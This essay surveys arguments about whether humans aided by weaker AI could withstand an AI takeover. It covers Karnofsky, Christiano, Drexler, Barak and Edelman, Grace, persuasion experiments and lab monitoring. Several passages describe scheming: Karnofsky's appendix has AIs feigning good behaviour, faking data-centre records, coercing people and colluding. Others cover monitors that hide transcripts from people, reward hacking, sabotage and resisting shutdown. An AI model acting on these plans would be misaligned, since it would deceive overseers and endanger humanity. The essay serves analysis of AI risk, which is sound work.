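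People might also try to bargain with one of the AIs. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), one participant suggested that a misaligned AI facing two others might prefer a deal with humanity. It could use humanity's resources to defeat its rivals and receive, say, 80% of the reachable universe, instead of the third it could expect from a three-way split. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could neither verify nor enforce the deal, and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful and rig any tool it gave them for checking its good faith. Lukas Finnveden, who had argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably unite against humanity, agreed that they might not, but doubted that people would credibly offer so much.

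Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences could not take part in the bargain between the AI that designs something and the AI that checks it, because they could not verify the commitment. An AI helper at about human level would be excluded too, and would have the same reasons as people to expect betrayal. The attacker might still hack or persuade the helper, or find that it had acquired similar goals in training, but could not rely on this kind of bargain. Yudkowsky would answer that such a helper is too weak to check a superintelligence's work. His case therefore depends on there being no useful level of ability at which a checker can spot a hidden flaw but can't verify a promised share of the universe. That is plausible for microscopic machines released into the open world, since their effects depend on a great deal that nobody understands. It is less plausible for mathematical proofs,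 which are usually much easier to check than to discover, and perhaps for some software.

### Defences built too late

In July 2025, in the same discussion, Yudkowsky repeated a challenge he had posted on X to people who expect gradual progress to keep defensive AI ahead of destructive AI. Chatbots had by then drawn some users into delusions or deepened existing ones, which people had begun to call AI-induced psychosis. He asked where he could find an AI that would talk people out of it. "Why was it not *already* built, beforehand?" He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, let alone paid for fast defences in advance.

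The example is stronger because there was no capability gap. The company whose chatbot encouraged a delusion had an equally capable model it could have used to argue against that delusion. But nobody foresaw the problem, built the remedy and got it to the people affected, many of whom would not have thought they needed it. An AI that took power by persuasion would create the same difficulty, since the people it had won over would see no reason to ask another AI for help.

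One example can't establish a general rule, though. The harm was new and affected a small share of users, so companies had much less reason to prepare for it than for an attack on their own systems. There was also no adversary trying to defeat the remedy, and Yudkowsky's question shows only that the remedy did not exist at the start. A remedy that arrives after the first cases can still prevent most of the damage from a recurring harm, but it is useless against a takeover that succeeds at the first attempt, so lateness matters much more in his argument than in ordinary product safety.

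Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that help from weaker AI will come too late assumes less about AI than their other reasons do. It doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or collusion between AIs, only that people keep waiting for a disaster before they pay to prevent it. The argument is weakest in fields like computer security, where defenders already have paying customers and frequent attacks to learn from. It is much stronger for persuasion and engineered disease, where humanity might not recover from the first serious attack.

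## Karnofsky's case in which the AI helpers join the attack

Yudkowsky and Soares expect help from weaker AI to come too late or achieve too little. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumes that people have as much AI help as they can afford and that the helpers change sides. In the main argument of his 2022 essay on Cold Takes, the AIs can do whatever a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer, and they win because there are so many of them.

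### Counting the copies

Developers spend far more computing power on training an AI system than on running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a system could run a very large number of copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy uses 10¹⁴ per second. The same computing power would then pay for

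10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of one copy's work. That is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for a year each.

Karnofsky says the copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. These comparisons don't account for the fact that copies need no sleep. If a person works 2,000 hours a year and a copy works all 8,760, the copies work as many hours as 1.3 billion people. Karnofsky also expects the copies to earn money for more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, which could bring their number into the billions.

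The essay assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, which was on the early side of Cotra's forecasts. Her central estimate of the computing power needed to run a copy is ten times Karnofsky's figure, and using it alone would cut the number of copies to 30 million. Her central estimate for training is higher too, by enough that using both would raise the number of copies, though it would delay the arrival date. The calculation also assumes that a developer who has paid for training can obtain the same amount of computing power again, which seems likely once the system can do well-paid work.

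### How many AIs developers run

The research institute Epoch AI has since made a similar estimate for a real company. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* concludes that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinking for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so if human and model tokens are worth the same, OpenAI's output equals that of about 80 million workers. But GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. These digital workers can do only the tasks AI could already do, so they are not equivalent to 7 million human employees.

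Karnofsky estimates the number of workers by dividing computing power by the amount the brain is supposed to need. With Epoch AI's figures, this gives about 100,000 workers, or a little over a million with his copies that need less computing power. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI would have needed about 270 years to perform his 10³⁰ operations. If its computing power doubled every year, roughly as its spending on computing did in the year to mid-2025, it could perform them in one year by about 2033. His date has therefore held up reasonably well as a hardware forecast.

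Developers have also begun to publish how many agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) they run internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for the company's own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's number. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June its agents had run for less time in total than its staff worked. The agents still needed supervision, and people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

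Outsiders can't fully check such figures. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Forecasts of the number of AI copies still run into the millions. *Counting AGIs*, a survey of these estimates, quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon working at more than ten times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario of very fast progress in which, by the end of 2027, a leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. However, many recent models do better when they spend more computation on each problem. If the first AI to match the best experts needs a lot of computation,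 AI experts at that level will be scarce at first for both attackers and defenders.

### From balance of power to united front

Up to this point the calculation includes only attacking AIs and people, so humanity is unaided. Karnofsky then considers the objection that if many companies and governments have AI, they might keep one another in check. He thinks this is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI and military technology. But if AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, he replies, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." In that case, each AI system that people acquire for their defence adds to the attackers' total. Karnofsky's scenario can contain exactly the same AIs as the aided baseline and differ only in whether the helpers are loyal to people.

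Karnofsky's appendix describes how the attack might go. Most of the AIs behave well for years, so people give them more work and more equipment. If the threat became obvious too early, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs therefore need an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and build weapons. They might recruit people to buy it for them, or threaten people into doing so. They might also take over a company's data centre and fake the records so that the machines seem to be earning profits as usual. Once the headquarters is strong enough, AIs elsewhere join the attack. People can shut down those they catch, but may then get little use out of their servers and robots.

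Loyal AI could interfere with this plan at many points. A bank's system might notice the payments, or an auditor's system might notice the faked records. Karnofsky suggests that the attacking AIs could take control of human weapons if they greatly outnumbered the people working on cybersecurity and could coordinate with the AIs "helping" those people. In his scenario, the attackers get past these defences because the AIs meant to provide them have joined the attack.

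Karnofsky thinks a world with very few AIs would in many ways be more dangerous. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone able to rent enough computers could run a great many AIs, so a single escaped AI could hack into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and grow. It would face little competition for resources such as server space.

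Karnofsky's appendix is in tension with his answer about the balance of power. If a lone AI is more dangerous because it has no competitors, then competitors would protect people unless they cooperated with it. His two cases are consistent only because he assumes that the AIs cooperate when there are many of them. Without that assumption, the appendix supports treating humanity armed with weaker AI as the opponent, since an escaped AI would find fewer unguarded servers in a world full of AIs with separate aims.

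### Would AIs from different developers cooperate?

Karnofsky assumes the AIs' cooperation as well as their motive. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people consistently build AIs that coordinate to overthrow them. In a footnote, he mentions that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other, which explains how they might communicate but not why they would agree.

Paul Christiano, who doubted that one company could overpower the world of 2014, accepts much of Karnofsky's picture of the future. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a world where AI runs factories and data centres, writes most code, would fight any war, and does most of the work of detecting and correcting bad behaviour by other AI. Christiano thinks that if all these systems wanted to disempower people, they would probably succeed, even in the futures he considers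 optimistic. He thought people would probably have been all right if every system trained with the methods of 2023 had turned on them that year. He and Karnofsky therefore largely agree about what AIs could eventually do if they united, and the risk depends mostly on whether they would.

The main reason to expect the AIs to unite is that they are trained in similar ways. Christiano argues that as AIs' work becomes harder for people to follow, developers will increasingly train them on measured results. An AI might then learn to care about the measurement itself and find that seizing control is the surest way to a perfect score. Systems trained in the same way could share this flaw, and would then all find takeover worthwhile at about the same time. They would also share an interest in stopping people from shutting them down or retraining them.

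Similar goals are not always compatible, though. Two AIs that each want as much matter and energy as possible are rivals even if they were trained alike, while two that each want a high score on their own computer can both be satisfied. Copies of one system are the most likely to cooperate. Fortune (2026) reported on swarms of OpenAI agents that cooperated, but those agents came from a single developer, so they are weak evidence about systems built by competitors.

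AIs with different owners also run on different machines, under different security teams, and their owners gain from exposing a competitor's failures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading labs, though OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb more of it within a few years. For now, a conspiracy among the leading labs' models would leave a good deal of hardware under others' control, much of it running weaker models.

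People can also reward AIs for reporting one another. Suppose an AI gains G if it joins a successful takeover, loses L if it joins a failed one, and receives R for reporting the plot, whatever happens. Joining pays only if the AI's estimate p of the chance of success satisfies

p > (L + R) / (L + G)

If G and L are both 10 and there is no reward, joining makes sense for the AI only if it thinks success is more likely than not. With a reward of 4 it needs 70% confidence, and with a reward of 10 or more joining is never worth it. AI 2027's forecasters and Vitalik Buterin disagree about whether AIs would rather deal with people or with each other, and part of that dispute is whether people could make the promise of a reward believable. Developers could also send their own AIs false invitations to conspire, so that an AI receiving a real one would have to suspect a test.

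### If only half of them coordinate

Let A be the AI workforce as a multiple of the human one, and count one AI as equal to one person. If half the AIs attack and the other half defend people, the ratio of attackers to defenders is

0.5A / (1 + 0.5A)

which stays below 1 however large A becomes. The table compares this with Karnofsky's case, and with one where people can't tell which AIs are loyal and shut down all the ones they still control, which happen to be the loyal half. The first row is his starting figure of 300 million copies.

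| AI workforce relative to human workforce | All AIs attack | Half attack, half defend | Half attack, loyal half shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.98 | 50 |

Karnofsky's argument from numbers fails if half the AIs are loyal and people know which half. If people don't know, the argument still works, but it needs a somewhat larger AI population. Attackers may not need a majority. If an hour of attack takes two hours of defence to counter, half the AIs are enough to win once the AI workforce is more than twice the human one, even if the loyal half fights back. If the attacking half includes all the most capable systems, people are left with only weaker AI to help them, which is the ordinary aided baseline.

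An even split might not last. Christiano compares the situation to a revolt, which has two stable outcomes. In the first, each AI behaves because it expects the others to crush or report a rebel. In the second, each rebels because it expects the others to rebel too. A war or another shock that weakens human control could tip the world from the first to the second. So could a cascade, in which odd behaviour by a few systems persuades others that control is slipping. By the formula above, if half the AIs are too few to win, p is close to zero and the rebels should give up. If half are enough, p is close to one and AIs that were loyal only out of caution should join the rebels. A lasting split requires some AIs that actually want people to stay in control, and their number matters far more than the number currently behaving well.

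Good behaviour is poor evidence of such loyalty. Christiano warned that if developers punish every small act of sabotage they catch, an AI may learn either to stop sabotaging or to attempt only something too big for anyone to correct. He found it unclear which it would learn. He called his conclusions speculative and put the probability of such outcomes at "tens of percent rather than, like, very likely".

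AI companies already rely heavily on automated checks. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, told a conference in June 2026 that on some days he manages tens of thousands of agents (Goldman, 2026), far more than anyone could watch. Mint describes a monitor that checks every agent action on Anthropic's platform before it takes effect. In August it analysed over a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000. Another system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. If the monitors shared the agents' goals, people would see only the transcripts the monitors chose to show them.

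## Drexler, Barak, Edelman and Grace on comparing AI with people who use AI

Some writers think every argument about takeover should assume that people have AI helpers such as Anthropic's monitors, because people will have used weaker AI for years by the time an AI can attempt a takeover.

### Services before agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a lone superintelligent agent like the one in Bostrom's scenario would probably come late. He expects advanced AI to take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems that each do a bounded job and together can do almost any job. A translation service might know more chemistry, history and psychology than any person, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could grow without any single system improving itself.

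Drexler argues that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as searching for better designs and testing them, and that AI can take these over a few at a time. AI therefore speeds up research well before any one system can do all of it. If somebody found a method that let a system improve itself, laboratories could use it in their ordinary research first. A self-directed superintelligent agent would then be one of many things that AI services could build. It would arrive among systems that already gave people excellent advice and security, and whose combined ability exceeded its own.

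Drexler thinks people could use this head start to build defences while nobody is resisting them. Designers would simulate contests between AI attackers and AI defenders, biasing the simulated physics towards the attackers but giving the defenders far more resources, and look for defences that hold with a wide margin. People would install these defences before any hostile agent existed, and monitor physical facilities closely enough to know the most that any untrusted actor could have built. This monitoring doesn't require anyone to understand what an AI is planning, and it would make the secret laboratory that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine harder to hide. For software, he notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security.

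An AI acting alone might still be faster than people who have to approve what their tools do. Drexler responds by separating tactics from strategy. People will hand over missile defence and financial trading to AI, where a fraction of a second counts, but they can take their time over strategy. American planners have spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that provides for an overwhelming strike at short notice. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer a list of excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one by instinct. This answer works for recognizable attacks, but less well against the covert preparation in Bostrom's scenario, where each step seems harmless and nothing sets off the planned response.

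Agents may also displace services because they save people the labour of defining each service's job, checking the result and deciding what to do next. Drexler replies that a combination of services can do anything a self-directed agent can, and that agents with stable, bounded jobs count as services. The agents that now work inside AI companies fit this description fairly well, since they carry out set tasks while people choose the priorities. But Drexler relied on differences between systems to prevent collusion, and one general model often does work that he assigned to many specialists, so a flaw acquired in training could affect both the AI programmer and the AI security monitor.

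Drexler has a fallback for developers whose only powerful system is one they do not trust. They could return to a saved version from before the trouble began, repeat its development with variations, and have the resulting systems compete to write the shortest program that can learn a wide range of tasks. A program kept that short has no room for geography, history or any other knowledge on which to base a plan against people. Developers could then train it from scratch as a trustworthy helper. A useful defender needs to know about the world, however, so the developers would have to put much of the missing knowledge back, though they would at least control what went in.

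The conclusion depends more on who gets the services first. Drexler writes that services "will (or readily could)" come before agents, allowing that people could choose otherwise. He expects somebody to build self-directed agents unless others actively prevent it, and he concedes that services would make this easier. He also accepts that if a developer's private tools speed up its own research steeply, it could get far ahead of everyone else. Inside that company, services would still have come before agents, but the rest of the world would have only older services. His argument about the order of development therefore supports the aided baseline only if the services spread, and his plan for defence needs governments to spend heavily on a threat that has not yet appeared.

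### Short-term helpers against a long-term planner

Defenders might need less of a head start if the attacker's main advantage were small, as Barak and Edelman argue it would be in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They call an AI's goals short-term if people can judge the results on their own merits, as they can with a program, a bridge design or a choice of shares to hold for a week. Long-term goals, such as raising a company's value over a decade or taking over the world, need a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has played out.

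Barak and Edelman compare two companies that both have AI engineers, one with a human chief executive and AI advisers, the other with an AI chief executive. They argue that a takeover would be a similar contest, between people who use short-term AI and a long-term AI that may use short-term AI as well. The takeover argument therefore requires both that somebody builds a powerful long-term AI and that long-term AI is so much more useful in several key fields that anyone without it falls far behind. Otherwise the attacker might be stronger than humanity is today but not stronger than people equipped with short-term AI.

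Barak and Edelman doubt that long-term AI would be so much more useful, because the world is hard to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast, so better information extends it only a little. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate then extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and measurements a million times as accurate by only about 40 days. Far enough ahead, a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Sophisticated planning should therefore help most over a middle range of time horizons, where engineers, doctors and lawyers work.

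They support this with test scores that the Swedish army collected from young men. Those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Future doctors had scored about 1.2 above, yet the executives earned three times as much. If quick reasoning were the key to leadership, they argue, companies would pick leaders from the top 0.1%. The scores show that companies don't choose leaders for reasoning ability alone, but they are weaker evidence about an AI that thinks far faster than any person and can run in thousands of copies, since no company has ever been able to appoint one.

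Long-term AI may also be hard to train. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a long sequence of actions, and each action might lead to a dead end, useful feedback becomes exponentially rarer as the sequence grows. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. A program learning chess can return to an earlier position and try again, which nobody can do with a war or an election. The limit is probably less strict than this suggests, because trainers can reward intermediate steps, and OpenAI's agents already complete some tasks that take a person hours.

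Barak and Edelman also give a reason to expect the AI helpers to stay loyal. Language models are trained to predict the next word in human text. Once a text has repeated "blah" ten times, another "blah" is easy to predict, so a model with the goal of maximizing its total score over a long passage might repeat the word on purpose. Language models don't do this, because training rewards each prediction separately. Similarly, a helper trained only to do its immediate task well would have no long-term goal that could lead it to betray its users. Barak and Edelman admit that training on short tasks might still produce long-term goals by accident, but they think preventing this is easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals. Their argument is strongest when training tasks are short and well defined, and it weakens as developers train agents on longer projects.

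A reader replied under the essay that an AI needs only one long-term plan that people can't match, so the essay would have to rule out every such plan. The argument from chaos has a more serious problem. A long-term planner doesn't have to foresee the next ten years, because it can revise its plan every day. Money, computing power and copies of itself would be useful in nearly any future, so it could collect them without knowing which future will come, as long as its long-term goal kept it persistent.

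The short-term skills would then decide the contest, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at many of these, including hacking. Both sides could use such skills. Barak and Edelman expect the defenders to do well because people could use short-term AI to greatly extend the range of provably secure software and to monitor long-term AI. But their argument about planning doesn't show that the defenders' tools would be as good as the attacker's, or that equally good tools would be enough to stop an attack.

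### Human level as a moving target

Grace gives a simpler reason for comparing AI with people who use AI, which is that "human level" keeps rising as people acquire new tools. An AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in 2022 who used the new image generators. If people always have access to a tool version of whatever agents can do, agents may never have an overwhelming advantage in the tasks that matter.

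Grace grants that an agent could keep three advantages over a person with a tool. There may be no equivalent tool, for instance if developers can't train a system to do some job without also producing an agent. An agent can take account of the final goal in every part of its work, whereas a tool that handles one piece of a problem has no information about what the piece is for. And an agent uses its own abilities more smoothly than a person uses a tool.

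Grace illustrates smoothness with arithmetic. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it more often than someone who has to find a calculator, and may buy cheaper groceries as a result. But for a single large financial decision, finding the calculator takes a negligible share of the time. She concludes that the gap between agents and people with tools may be small for large, important tasks, such as advanced science. She expects agents to have a bigger advantage in rapid dealings with people and in strategic situations that change quickly.

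How much this protects people depends on whether a takeover looks more like one large decision or many small ones. Suppose that using a tool takes a person 30 seconds each time. That adds less than 0.1% to a decision that takes ten hours. If the ten hours are instead made up of 1,200 half-minute decisions, the person needs twenty hours and the agent still needs ten. Choosing a national defence policy resembles the single decision, while fighting off an intruder in a computer network resembles the 1,200. People can avoid the delay by letting their tools act without approval, but then the tools are agents too, and people have to be able to trust them.

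Cost pushes in the same direction. Grace points out that agents are at a disadvantage in the job market because employers can't be sure what the agents want, so a person with a tool may get the job where trust matters. An employer will weigh the wages it saves against the harm it expects an untrustworthy agent to do to the company, but it has much less reason to count harm to others, who would bear nearly all the harm from a takeover. So companies will probably replace people with agents sooner than would be best for society, even if every company judges its own risk correctly.

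Grace next considers headroom, the room for improvement above what people already achieve. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful person already plays perfectly. Forks have little, because existing designs already provide most of the value a fork can offer. Weather forecasting may also have little, because it is so hard that even a superhuman forecaster might not see much further ahead. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, especially where thinking speed limits the work or people use clumsy methods.

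An AI lawyer can beat a human lawyer, but if both sides hire AI lawyers, the results may be much as before. In contests like this, room to improve on human performance therefore favours an attacker only while the defenders lack similar systems. Grace also imagines a world in which advertising becomes much better but resistance to it soon does too, so people never become much easier to manipulate than they are now.

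Like Weyl, Grace thinks human power comes mostly from society rather than from individual intelligence. Even with a mathematician as able as John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. Cleverness counts for more in work that depends on the few best people in a field. If no human can solve a certain mathematical problem, the first AI to solve it surpasses both every individual and society as a whole on that problem.

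Grace writes that her case about tools is "not an argument that humans might be better than AI systems". If the gap in ability is smaller, AI systems gain power more slowly, and people have more time to respond, for example by subsidising human work or putting AI systems at an economic disadvantage. She thinks AI would still be likely to outcompete people in the end if nothing else changed. The value of the moving target argument therefore depends on whether people use the extra time.

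### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the most influential recent version of this outlook, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, leaving people a great deal of time to respond. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a rival species. They offer this comparison as a description of AI now, a prediction for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars discuss one another's work, they expect slow change because innovation and adoption depend on people and institutions, and a company can't speed these up by buying more chips. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI safety laws aimed at catastrophic harm would be premature.

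If they are right, people will have lived with each generation of AI for years before the next arrives, much as the aided baseline assumes. Consistent with this, in *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend making society resilient as the main way to deal with catastrophic risks. They meant to state a worldview, not to answer the arguments for superintelligence point by point.

Slow adoption also puts defenders at a disadvantage, though. A hospital may take years to install AI that protects its network, but an attacker doesn't need the hospital's approval to use AI. Slow adoption protects people when the attacker also depends on institutions, for example because it needs factories or official permission, but it mainly delays the defence when the attacker needs only an internet connection.

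A critic on the forum LessWrong, in a reply titled *ai is not normal technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but disputes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. Experiments now provide good evidence on persuasion, the superpower that Barak and Edelman found hardest to believe in. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps.

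### A test of persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell participants which kind they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

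The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers. The debaters chose the topics for everyone and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

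| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual debater, layperson or tournament winner did better than the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups.

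In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The canvassers, who came from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. These are small sums, and giving to a well-known charity is very different from helping an AI escape, but the result shows that the effect extends to what people do.

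Barak and Edelman's remark about the dog looks wrong for short text conversations. Their main argument still holds, because persuading someone in 14 minutes is a short-term task by their definition, and they expected AI to surpass people at marketing. The results also show that it is possible to be more persuasive than the best human persuaders.

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's messages as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed, and the number of claims closely predicted the effect across all the groups. A person who only consulted an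 AI between messages would face the same limit, since reading and approving 294 words takes about a minute. Grace expected agents to keep an advantage in this kind of rapid exchange.

Debaters in the experiments could practise against an AI and study what it would have written, but they had to compose every message themselves. The people being persuaded had no AI assistant, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the conversations. The results are therefore strong evidence about the unaided baseline in this field, but the experiments did not test the aided baseline.

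An assistant might help, because participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy with an automated system that picked out each claim and checked it by searching the web. A similar system could run during a conversation and warn the reader. It would only need to find errors, not be as persuasive as the attacker, so a weaker AI could do the job. But an attacker could respond by choosing only true claims that support its case, which a fact-checker could not flag. Telling people that a message comes from AI is unlikely to be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

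Persuasion also wears off. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. An AI trying to change a nation's politics would have to keep talking to people, which would give their friends, newspapers and AI assistants repeated chances to answer it. But an AI trying to persuade a guard to connect it to the internet needs the guard to agree only once, so an assistant would have to be present from the start, perhaps because the employer requires it.

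## Christiano on defenders whose AI is as good as the attacker's

AI assistance protects defenders less if the attacker's AI is much better than theirs. Defenders would be in the strongest position if their AI were equally good and they also had far more money, computers and land. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers such a case, in which misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people with aligned AI control the other 99%. He hopes that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources would end up being used for things people like.

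This hope depends on the assumption in the essay's title. For any strategy that a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources must have a matching strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it. People need that flexibility because, unlike an AI that wants paperclips, they don't yet know what they want in the long run. In the simplest case, a misaligned AI has a scheme for getting rich, and an aligned AI can run the same scheme and give its users the profits.

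The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In Christiano's version, the defenders' AI would use whatever method the attacker used to find its plan, rather than watch the attacker and copy its moves. It therefore has to be as good at planning as the attacker. In the terms of the aided baseline, the capability gap is zero.

### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano takes the underlying argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which models the contest as a game in which players divide a total of 1. Each player chooses an action, and these choices, together with some unknown facts about the world, determine the players' shares. The game is symmetric, meaning that the rules treat every player alike. Taylor proves that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k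 − 1)/k, whatever the unknown facts are.

To prove the case k = 100, suppose there are 1,000 players and the attacker controls ten of them. The other 990 split into 99 groups of ten. Each group draws its actions at random with the same probabilities as the attacker, independently of the other groups, which it can do without knowing why the strategy works. A hundred groups of ten are now playing the same strategy, so by symmetry each expects a hundredth of the total, and the 99 together expect 99%.

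A majority can sometimes do much better. If the rules reward only players who choose the most popular action, a majority can pick one at random, and everyone else has to guess which. But a commenter pointed out that the guarantee in Taylor's theorem can't be improved in general, because in some symmetric games a coalition just short of two-thirds of the players gets no more than half of the total.

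The 99% is an average, so it doesn't rule out a takeover. If a single winner takes everything, each of the hundred equal groups has a 1% chance of winning, and people's expected share is still 99%. The argument then implies a 1% chance of a takeover, or less if the 99 human groups help one another.

Taylor admits that the majority has to know something about the attacker's strategy, and that real strategies depend on circumstances. A plan to seize the data centre next door doesn't help someone who lives elsewhere, so people would have to copy the attacker's general method of turning its position into resources. People also gain nothing by discovering the best strategy after the attack if that strategy is to strike first. An equally good AI could discover it beforehand, but its users would then have to agree to attack a system that had not yet done anything wrong.

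### What the attacker can do and people can't

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and he thinks the most important is that people may not have aligned AI. If every smart AI that people can build would try to fill the universe with paperclips, then building one serves the goals of anyone who wants paperclips and badly harms everyone else.

In a comment reviewing the essay, Rohin Shah was puzzled about how the world would reach a 99 to 1 split. If developers fail to align their AI and deploy it anyway, he expects the misaligned systems to get most of the resources. The split could arise if people had mostly solved alignment but still built a few misaligned systems, by accident or out of malice. The starting figures therefore depend on most AI being loyal.

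Even with loyal AI, people are physically fragile. They have to stay alive, partly so that their AI can ask them what they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. Christiano notes that machines also depend on complicated infrastructure, which might be a bigger or smaller weakness than human fragility. It looks bigger at present, because a plague would leave nobody to run the power stations and chip factories. This dependence would stop protecting people once robots could do that work.

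If an aligned AI does whatever its user wants, an attacker can also redirect it by persuading the user. People could protect themselves by talking to others only in carefully controlled settings, but Christiano doubts that they would accept this, since isolation from other people is a greater sacrifice than isolation from physical danger. A simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might also spread more easily than the subtle mixture of things most people care about. The recent persuasion experiments make this kind of attack more worrying than it was in 2019, although most of the effect they measured faded within months.

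A minority can also make threats that a majority has no use for. Suppose 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% could threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The 99% can't copy this, because they would be threatening their own property. Taylor's model excludes such threats by fixing the total. Lukas Finnveden made this point in the comments on Christiano's essay, noting that the real world is not zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is not always the other's loss. Christiano had no strong view on how serious the problem is but could imagine it being a big deal. This failure undermines the reassuring 99% figure the most, because a credible threat could raise the minority's share from 1% to 50% without any growth.

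AIs might also find it easier to work together than people do. If their goals are simple and explicit, they can agree on a compromise goal and pursue it together. People who only want to keep their options open have to decide who controls what they produce together. Christiano suggests that they could divide the proceeds, vote on how to use them or hold a lottery for control, and he thinks this would work well enough. His answer only covers people whose AI is loyal, so it doesn't help if the attacker can recruit the defenders' AI.

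Finally, people spend money on things other than long-run influence. If the AI invests its whole 1% in gaining influence and people invest a tenth of their 99%, the AI has 1 part against their 9.9, so its share of influence is 1/10.9, or about 9%. If people invested only a hundredth, its share would be about half. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority could partly undo, for example by taxing savers.

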